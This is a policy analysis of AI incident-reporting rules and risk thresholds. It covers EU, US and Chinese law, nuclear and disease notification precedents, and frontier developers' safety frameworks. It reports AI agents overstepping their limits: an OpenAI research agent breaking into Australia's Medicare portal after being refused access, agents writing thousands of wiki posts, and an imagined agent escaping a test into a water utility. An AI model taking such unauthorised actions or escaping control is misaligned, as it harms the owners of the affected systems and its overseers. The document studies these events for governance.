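| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | First recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
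| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign it | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | The same |
| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control or theft of weights that causes death or injury; some deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour duty, a suitable authority such as the police |
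| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A definition close to California's | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour duty, a suitable authority |
| China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, since November 2025 | Cybersecurity incidents in the top three of four grades | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 for central state bodies, 4 for most other operators | Sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure; usually the provincial cyberspace office for others |

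When a reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. PolicyRisk's summary of the law adds that they also begin if the developer reasonably believes one has occurred. The reasonable-belief condition makes it harder for a company to delay its report by prolonging its investigation.

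China's deadlines are the shortest, but they apply to the operator of the network that suffers the incident, whether or not AI was involved. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into a hospital, the hospital would have to report the break-in, provided it noticed. Beijing would learn quickly about damage to important Chinese networks, but might not learn that a Chinese agent had entered a computer abroad.

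The American laws cover developers but leave out most of the incidents of 2026. The California Legislature defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception undermines the developer's controls or monitoring, substantially increases catastrophic risk, and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes an almost identical clause in New York's law. An agent that breaks into a foreign government's server without hurting anyone would usually fall outside both definitions.

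Some misbehaviour also falls outside the European rules, as when OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that this fitted neither the Code's category of cybersecurity breaches nor its categories of serious harm. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws would not cover such events either. He wanted lawmakers to expand those laws because voluntary disclosure "has its limits".

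Reports may also fail to reach the office that needs them. California officials may pass an incident report to the governor, the legislature, state agencies or the federal government, but they don't have to, and the law does not mention foreign governments. A federal reporting rule would therefore help more with the first step than another state law would. California's law already allows for one, since the state's emergency office can let developers comply with an equivalent or stricter federal rule instead of the state's.

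### How states warn one another about nuclear accidents

The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later. The United States, China and Russia are all parties.

The duty applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another state's safety. The state where the accident happened must "forthwith" notify the states that may be affected, either directly or through the IAEA, of the accident's time, place and nature. It must then supply the information it has on the cause, the release, the weather and its protective measures, and update this as the situation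 develops. Each party names a contact point, and the IAEA's is open around the clock.

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has two large gaps. It requires states to give notice "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours, and it lets the state that had the accident judge first whether it matters abroad. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its Mayak nuclear complex there was responsible, and no state reported a release. The levels measured in Europe were too low to endanger health, so the responsible state could have argued that the convention did not apply. A duty to report any escape of an AI agent into another country would leave less room for this argument than a duty to report "significant" escapes.

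The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) helps governments describe events in the same terms. It runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident, and each level is meant to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Officials judge an event by the harm to people and the environment, the failure of barriers inside the plant, and the loss of "defence in depth", the layers of protection that should prevent an accident. An event with no physical consequences can still reach level 3 if very little protection remained. Countries in the system are asked to report events at level 2 or above within 24 hours.

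This would suit AI incidents because most of those in 2026 did little physical damage but exposed missing safeguards. According to the text published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories of the Paris Declaration saw value in sharing "precursor signals of serious harm" as well as incidents. They could use an AI version of INES to rate those signals.

INES is much less useful for deciding whether to send the first warning. Japan rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 soon after it began in March 2011, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 after a month. Rating an accident requires facts that nobody has on the first day, and the country that assigns the rating may prefer a low number. Governments should therefore send the warning first and rate the incident later.

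### Four questions about disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations handle early uncertainty better. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require a report to the World Health Organization (WHO). For other events, officials answer four questions from Annex 2:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
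4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. Under a separate provision, countries should be able to assess urgent events within 48 hours. WHO can also act on reports from other sources and ask the government to confirm them, and the government must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours. Refusing to report an outbreak therefore doesn't stop WHO from taking it up.

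Compliance has varied. In April 2009 the United States told WHO about a new swine flu within days of identifying the first cases. On 31 December 2019, WHO's China office found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health authority. WHO asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, later than the rules allow. Even a precise deadline works only if governments are willing to meet it, and WHO cannot fine those that miss it.

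Outsiders can detect radiation and disease without help from the state responsible, so a state that hides them risks being caught. Outsiders are much less likely to be able to trace an AI agent. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic contacted in July had noticed the intrusion by Anthropic's models. An AI warning system would therefore depend more on developers' honesty than the nuclear and health systems do, and it would need a way for victims to ask whose agent had entered their systems.

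### The Medicare case

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Governments could adapt the test in Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations to decide when to warn each other about AI incidents. Entry into another country's systems would replace the international spread of disease as a criterion, and the risk that a government mistakes an accident for an attack would replace the risk of trade restrictions.

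| Question | What officials could have known in August | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the actual or likely harm serious? | The agent reached health statistics and internal file names, with no sign of personal data | No |
| Is the behaviour unusual or unexpected? | The agent had a research task and broke in after the portal refused it access | Yes |
| Has the system entered another country's computers, or might it? | An American company's agent ran commands on an Australian government server | Yes |
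| Could the affected state mistake the event for an attack? | Nobody had told Australia whose agent it was | Possibly |

The second and third answers are enough to require notice, even though Australia's deputy prime minister later called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. That seems right, because a criminal could also have used the portal's flaw, and the government could not fix it without knowing about it.

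The second question would become less useful over time. If agents broke into foreign websites every week, officials could no longer call a break-in unexpected, and one that did little harm might no longer have to be reported. A common rule could avoid this by requiring governments to report every unauthorised entry into a government or critical system, as the health regulations do for every case of smallpox.

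Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed what happened next from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The dates below are Australian.

| Period | Length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August: OpenAI has not yet documented the break-in | Up to 54 days | Live monitoring of agents |
| 12 August to 10 September: OpenAI knows, but Australia does not | At least 29 days | A reporting deadline |
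| 10 to 11 September: OpenAI's email waits in an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 35.5 hours | A contact point with staff on duty |
| 11 to 15 September: the agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 4 days | Faster technical checks, or a precautionary shutdown |
| 15 to 19 September: the news reaches the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | 4 days | A rule on whom the agency must tell |

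A deadline would have shortened only the second delay. If the clock had started on 12 August, a 24-hour limit would have brought the notice forward by 28 days, New York's 72-hour limit by 26 and California's 15-day limit by 14. The first delay, which was the longest, ended only when OpenAI reviewed billions of old test and training runs and found the break-in. A common standard therefore needs a duty to look for incidents as well as to report them.

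OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave a common reason for the second delay when he told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

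Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), and the Australian government is considering such a rule. But an Australian law might be hard to enforce against a company that has not yet told anyone what its agents did. A reporting duty in the developer's own country would be easier to enforce, because its regulator could inspect the company's records.

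### Where analysts would draw the line for the United States and China

Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel in September, but they still need to define what would trigger its use. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that Bessent wants either government to be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an incident would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash.

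Analysts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds for a warning. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

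If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, Triolo's threshold would have required a warning, but Chan's would not. Triolo's is better for preventing misunderstandings, since a government that finds an American agent on its servers will want an explanation even if nothing broke. But it could produce many notices. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about cybersecurity incidents involving its agents.

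The two governments could use both lines if they treated them differently. Technical offices could notify each other of every confirmed intrusion into a government or critical system within 72 hours. An incident that threatened lives or essential services would need a call within an hour, and Sisson's nuclear cases would go to the leaders at once. These deadlines are suggestions that no exercise has tested. The one-hour deadline would probably have to run from when the government heard of the incident, because it cannot pass on what a company has not yet reported.

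Triolo expected each side to need dedicated technical staff, either in its existing AI safety institutions or in a new regulator. These staff could compare logs and internet addresses, which a diplomat could not easily do. They would also need the authority to send a first notice without waiting for a minister. In Australia, the cybersecurity team spent about four days confirming the flaw and informing executives before the country's signals intelligence agency heard of it.

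Earlier talks between the United States and China suggest limiting the channel to warnings. When officials from the two countries met in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to American export controls, according to participants who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally saw American proposals to limit a capability as a trap. Both governments became interested again in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared. A warning does not require the other side to give up any capability, so officials should be able to agree on a warning channel without first settling what either country may build.

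### What the message should say

Suppose country A writes to country B two hours after the imaginary Heron agent entered B's water utility. It could send this:

> An AI agent escaped from a company's test in our country and entered the computers of your water utility. We have found no sign that any person ordered this. The company has stopped its model, but the agent is still running, now using another model on a server in country C. The utility has cancelled the passwords we know the agent stole. We attach the accounts and internet addresses it used so you can look for it elsewhere. We do not yet know whether it changed any pump settings. Our technical staff are on this line now and will write again within four hours.

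The attachment is the most useful part, because it lets B search its other networks without waiting for A to finish investigating. The sentence about the pumps also matters, since B might otherwise assume that A had checked them.

California and New York require different information. A report under New York's law must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it was connected with internal use of the model, according to IRMI. Those details help a regulator supervise a company, but a victim needs to know how to find the agent and shut it out. The European Code is a better guide for later messages because it requires updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution, although four weeks would be much too long to wait for an update while an agent is still active.

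OpenAI's email to Australia was fairly good by this measure. OpenAI explained how the model had made the server carry out instructions, listed what the model had read and changed, and offered a briefing. But it called the incident a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to an inbox where staff expected tips from the public. The agency first rated the impact as low and did not involve the AI Safety Institute until the minister's office asked about it.

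### False alarms, silence and secrets

Early warnings will sometimes be wrong. An error is acceptable if the sender has only asked the other side to check its logs, but more serious if the warning leads someone to disconnect a hospital. The sender should therefore state in the first message how certain it is, and keep the facts separate from any request for action. Governments should also be able to withdraw a warning without penalty, as California lets developers amend their reports.

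A correct warning can also fail if it doesn't reach the people who need it. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance about the launch of a research rocket, but the notice did not reach Russia's radar operators. They took the rocket for a possible nuclear missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Regular test messages between the AI offices would be an easy way to find such a gap before a real warning has to get through.

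A notice does not prove that an incident was an accident, because a government behind a deliberate attack could send the same notice. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it was unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The sender's conduct after the warning would be better evidence. A government that stops the agent, hands over its addresses and preserves the logs for inspection gives up much of what an attacker would want to keep. These steps cannot rule out deception, but they make it harder.

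Governments and companies may also stay silent because they expect to be punished for speaking. South Africa reported the Omicron coronavirus variant to WHO on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A developer that reports an intrusion may face lawsuits, bad publicity and demands for a ban. Aviation offers a partial remedy. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation through a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. An AI rule could likewise reduce the penalty for an incident reported on time and increase it for one the developer concealed, while leaving victims free to claim compensation.

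Confidentiality would also help both the developer and the victim. Australian officials worried that OpenAI might announce the Medicare breach before they were ready, and an executive at the agency planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A short delay is reasonable while the victim repairs its systems, but an open-ended delay could let a company and a government hide an embarrassing failure together. The agreement should therefore set a date by which at least a summary becomes public.

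A warning can also reveal secrets to a rival. It may show that the sender's monitoring failed, or that its newest model can find flaws nobody else knows about. Triolo said that how long the US-China channel lasts would depend on how it protects sensitive information, and Chan suggested starting with limited technical details that reveal little. The sender can leave out the model's weights, training methods and test scores, because the victim doesn't need them to remove the agent.

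The flaw the agent used is harder to leave out, because the victim needs to know about it to keep other intruders away. But the sender's intelligence services may be using the same flaw to spy on the victim. If an agreement required full technical disclosure, they would have to give up that access after every accident, so they would probably press their government to delay the notice or call the incident minor. A more realistic agreement would require the sender to disclose at least the systems the agent entered, the accounts and addresses it used, and any programs it left behind. The victim could often remove the agent with that information, though it might have to find the flaw on its own.

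## Which thresholds do developers and laws use now?

A threshold should make a developer or regulator act before an incident, unlike a warning, which a government sends afterwards. Laws mostly decide which developers they cover by how much computation was used to train a model. Developers mostly look at what a model can do to decide when it needs stronger safeguards. Hardly anyone has stated what level of catastrophic risk would be too high.

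### Compute thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). California's line for a frontier model, 10²⁶, is ten times higher. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts with a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Suppose an imaginary model, Heron, uses all of its trillion parameters on each of the 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) in its training data. Its training would take about 6 × 10¹² × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is six times the European threshold but 60% of the Californian one. Heron would therefore have extra duties in Europe, but it would not count as a frontier model in California unless later refinement added another 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

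Training-compute thresholds can be applied earlier than any other kind. EU law requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will. The developer can then argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

Both exceptions are necessary because compute is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less accurate as training methods improve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the example of efficiency tripling each year. At that rate, developers could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model after three years with about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds. A fixed threshold also misses small models trained specifically for biology or hacking, and it covers large models that pose no unusual danger.

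### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do or help a person do, so someone has to test the model to tell whether it has crossed one. Testing can begin before the model is finished. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes "early warning evaluations" with alert levels meant to flag a model that might cross a threshold before its next full assessment. The company promises a full assessment before it first releases a new model to outsiders, but its own staff may already be using the model by then.

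Tests can also miss capabilities. Google DeepMind warns that other people may work much harder than its own testers to bring out a model's capabilities, so it wants its tests to err on the side of caution.

The table paraphrases the thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the 2026 frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared this version of OpenAI's framework with those of its rivals.

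| Risk | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | High: meaningfully helps people with basic technical training create known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human help | Known weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage. New weapons: replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would need | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". A lower, "tracked" level covers significant but not severe harm. Both include radiological and nuclear threats |
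| Cyber | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | None | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
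| Automated AI research | High: is worth as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024. Critical: fully automates research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost; or AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation | Acceleration: has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates. Automation: could replace any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

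The three companies' thresholds are most alike for known biological and chemical weapons, but OpenAI and Anthropic describe the user by training, while Google DeepMind does so by resources. A wealthy amateur or a poor expert could therefore fit one description but not the other.

Thresholds differ most on cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues found in July 2026 that Anthropic had no cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy had described a worrying level of hacking ability but left the exact threshold undecided, and the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category. Anthropic still tests its models' hacking skills. It also has a separate compliance document with risk tiers for cyberattacks, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). But outsiders cannot tell from its main safety policy which test result would require stronger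 safeguards. This omission is serious because Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during tests in 2026.

OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks had no counterpart at either of the other two companies. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in its unreleased Astra model. In September it named Astra its first model at that level. Google DeepMind's only cyber threshold would not have distinguished such a model from a much weaker one that had also crossed it. Microsoft's top level is closer to OpenAI's. In the wording Jackson and colleagues reproduce, it includes helping experts with ample resources carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

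The companies have also begun to describe loss of control. Google DeepMind's new tracked level applies when a model is aware enough of its situation, and good enough at getting around basic oversight, that the company cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control. Anthropic's policy covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results later. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* listed long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards among the areas the company was still studying, so OpenAI had no settled threshold for the behaviour its own agents showed in July 2026.

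### How one model gets several answers

Suppose an experienced hacker sets up Heron, which then by itself finds and exploits unknown flaws in ordinary business software. An expert team would need about two weeks to find each flaw, and Heron does it for a fifth of what the team would cost. Analysts expect software makers to repair the flaws before criminals can do severe damage. The table applies the companies' cyber thresholds to these results, using the wording that Jackson and colleagues collected for Amazon, Magic and Meta.

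| Threshold | Does Heron cross it? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Yes | It automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | No | It has not attacked well-defended critical systems |
| Google DeepMind | No, if the analysts are right | They do not expect harm on a severe scale |
| Amazon | No | Only experienced hackers benefit, and Amazon's line concerns moderately skilled ones |
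| Magic | Probably not | The cost falls fivefold, and Magic's line is tenfold |
| Meta | No | Meta's line concerns flaws that take expert teams at least a month to find |
| Anthropic | There is no line to cross | Its policy has no cyber threshold |

The results differ mainly because OpenAI's threshold is based on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's is based on how much harm would follow. Anterola and colleagues think that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, but conclude that a capability could meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. If software makers became slower to fix their software, Heron could cross Google DeepMind's threshold without changing.

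The companies also use different baselines to measure how much help a model gives. Google DeepMind compares the model with a world without generative AI. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for new weapons assumes access to the best AI models of 2023. Amazon compares a model with other publicly available research and tools. As those tools improve, each new model adds less to them, so Amazon's threshold becomes harder to cross even if the danger to the public keeps growing. A common standard would need one fixed baseline to avoid this.

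The thresholds for AI research differ in similar ways. If Heron could do the work of every researcher at four times their cost, it would cross Anthropic's line but probably not Google DeepMind's, which requires roughly equal cost. Anthropic's other test, a doubling of the rate of progress, is more demanding than it sounds because it means two years' progress in one. If more computing and better methods normally let developers get nine times as much out of their training each year, a doubled rate would let them get 9 × 9 = 81 times as much. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that the line is not crossed if AI speeds up research while other problems keep overall progress steady. OpenAI's High level could still apply in that case, because it concerns the help each researcher receives.

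### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold combines the likelihood of a harm with its size. For example, a government might tolerate at most a one-in-10,000 chance each year that a model contributes to 1,000 deaths. The estimated risk would depend on the model's users and safeguards as well as its abilities, so Heron could be acceptable as a service for vetted security firms but unacceptable as open weights. A developer can make a rough forecast early, but it can't make a useful estimate until it has tested the model and chosen how to release it.

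The laws of California and New York contain half of such a threshold, since their line for catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage) measures only the size of the harm. California's law also limits the definition to three routes:

- expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight;
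- escape from the control of its developer or user.

California's legal definition covers only "foreseeable and material" risks but sets no minimum probability. A developer facing a one-in-1,000 risk must judge for itself whether that is material. California also sets no level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model.

The companies' own definitions describe much worse disasters. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and covers legal definitions like California's in separate documents. A chemical attack that killed 60 people would count as a catastrophe under California's definition but fall far below both companies' descriptions.

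Numerical estimates of likelihood are scarce because experts disagree on how to calculate them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the usual method to a 1975 American study of nuclear reactors. Engineers divided an accident into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the results. This works when people can list most of the ways a machine can fail. Such a list is harder to make for AI models, because they can do many kinds of work in unpredictable settings and can fail in ways that hide their errors.

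Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts to list open questions about how to build and check such estimates. The European code of practice tells companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term. It also asks them to set measurable risk tiers but lets them choose where those tiers lie. Two companies could therefore follow the code and still accept very different levels of risk.

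### The Chinese frameworks

None of the 12 developer policies METR compared came from a company in mainland China. The closest Chinese equivalent is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation. It is a voluntary guide for developers of general-purpose AI and covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

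The framework sets a red line at unacceptable risk and a yellow line below it as an early warning. A model below both lines is in the green zone and needs only routine precautions. Assessors place a model by considering where people will use it, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make that harm possible. This is broader than a test of ability alone, and it resembles Google DeepMind's approach of combining early alerts with a judgement about harm.

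Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the method to Chinese and foreign models in mid-2025. It found that none had crossed a red line but most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion. It could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Those models are now well behind the frontier, but the exercise still shows that a Chinese institute was willing to go beyond listing shared fears and publish judgements about dangerous abilities, including those of Chinese companies' models.

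The AI Safety Governance Framework, from the Chinese standards committee TC260, lists dangers similar to those in American developers' thresholds. Its second version, published in September 2025, warns about misuse of knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and about people losing control of AI. It suggests grading risks by where and how widely people use a system and how capable the system is. The framework is guidance and sets no compute limit or test score above which a developer must hold back a frontier model.

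China sets numerical pass marks in a national standard that is mainly about prohibited content, such as political subversion and discrimination. Under the standard, in force since November 2025, providers of generative AI services should show that at least 90% of sampled answers are acceptable and that the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Chinese officials and companies therefore have experience with shared numerical tests, which could help in negotiations. But a refusal rate is weak evidence of what a model could do if someone removed its safeguards.

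### How the companies' frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, found that companies rarely specified safeguards in advance. It gave the 12 companies a median overall score of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall at the time.

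Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Combining the companies' best practices gave a score of only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, compared with 75% on governance. One explanation in the study is that companies can copy governance from older industries but still have to invent parts of the risk analysis.

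The ratings are a fair guide to how much outsiders could hold a company to, but a weaker guide to how safe it was, because reviewers scored written promises. The scoring also relied partly on judgement and used a standard from industries with decades of practice. Two of the documents have since changed. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, is positive about the company's new tracked levels and stronger security baseline but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

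Some companies had not set basic thresholds. Anterola and colleagues report that METR found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 policies. On cyberattacks, Jackson and colleagues found that Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the risk without setting a threshold, while xAI relied on what it called a "basic refusal policy". These gaps matter beyond the companies because, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks are a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

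A developer's threshold can also change in response to competitors. Google DeepMind may judge a release acceptable partly because similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public. That is reasonable for one company, since withholding its model might prevent little harm. But if every company reasoned this way, the first careless release would lower the standard for the rest.

### Why developers prefer words to numbers

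Developers argue that an exact threshold could be wrong. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance because they might miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and because its most accurate tests changed often. It also dropped a rule that required a sixfold safety margin between a model and the next threshold, because the science could not support an exact figure. Google DeepMind accepts some subjective analysis because methods for assessing AI risk are still developing.

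Anthropic's experience supports this argument. It revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that the idea had been hard to make measurable. A treaty that had copied the April wording would have been out of date in little more than three months. Anthropic also concedes that flexibility may leave developers with very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

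The argument is much stronger for tests than for limits on tolerable harm. A company could state the highest chance of 1,000 deaths it would accept and still replace its tests every month. Outsiders could then challenge its estimate and would notice if it later accepted a higher chance. Companies may also leave the number out because courts and regulators could hold them to a published limit.

Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their models and whether that case is good enough. Where governments take on this role, Anthropic wants them to harmonise their standards of evidence, so that a developer could not satisfy one country with an argument that another would reject.

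## How could a common threshold be calculated?

Some developers base their cyber thresholds on what a model can do and others on the harm it could cause, so Anterola and colleagues propose converting both into the average harm a model would add each year. They want a common minimum that outsiders can check, with companies free to set stricter thresholds. The calculation is most developed for cyberattacks. They found too little evidence to set a number for biological weapons, and for automated AI research they measure the pace of progress instead of harm.

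### Expected harm in an invented case

The calculation starts from a simple product:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Expected harm is an average over many possible years, so the harm in any one year may be much higher or lower. Suppose that without AI, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to extort money from companies. If 2% succeed and each success costs the victim $5 million, the baseline expected harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × $5 million, or $100 million a year.

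Suppose a developer offers the imaginary model Heron to the public. Attempts rise to 1,200 and the success rate to 3%, so the expected harm becomes 1,200 × 0.03 × $5 million, or $180 million. That is $80 million a year more than without Heron. The extra attempts alone would have added $20 million and the higher success rate alone $50 million. The other $10 million arises because the extra attempts also succeed at the higher rate.

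The last step is to multiply the added harm by a multiplier for how the model is released. Public access through the developer's own service has a multiplier of 1. If vetting users cut the harm to a tenth, the multiplier would be 0.1 and the added harm would be $8 million. For open weights, the multiplier might be 2 because users could remove Heron's safeguards, which would bring the added harm to $160 million.

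### The figures for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues estimate that cybercrime without AI causes $500 billion in harm a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They took this estimate from a 2026 study by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who drew on British and American surveys of victims and on worldwide security spending. The FBI's figure for 2024 was $16.6 billion, but it covers only losses reported to the bureau.

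They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. Phishing for passwords accounts for $80 billion, assuming that 10% of 80 million yearly attempts succeed and each success costs $10,000. Large ransomware attacks on companies account for $100 billion, assuming 50,000 attempts, a 50% success rate and $4 million per success.

The paper then estimates the effect of giving the public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. For phishing, it assumes 20% more attempts and a 12% success rate among the extra ones, which adds $19.2 billion. For large ransomware attacks, it assumes 10% more attempts and a 60% success rate, which adds $12 billion. The 60% comes from an AISI test in which the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six out of ten tries. Over all ten kinds of attack, the total is $67.9 billion a year.

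| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm per year | Range across the baseline's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public service | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted users | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Internal use | Close to 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

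Some multipliers vary with the attacker's skill. Vetting would keep out most amateurs, but a foreign intelligence service could set up a company that looked like a legitimate customer.

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, the damage figure in the Californian and New York laws. The total for public access exceeds that figure at every baseline in the range, and the total for vetted access stays below it. A developer would need to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring the total below $1 billion. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the laws' figure applies to a single incident and the totals add up a year of mostly small crimes.

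They also warn that the success rates, numbers of attempts and multipliers are mostly their own illustrative values, and that nobody should use them to decide on a release without independent validation. They chose the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion, so the large share for phishing is an assumption, and much of the result depends on it.

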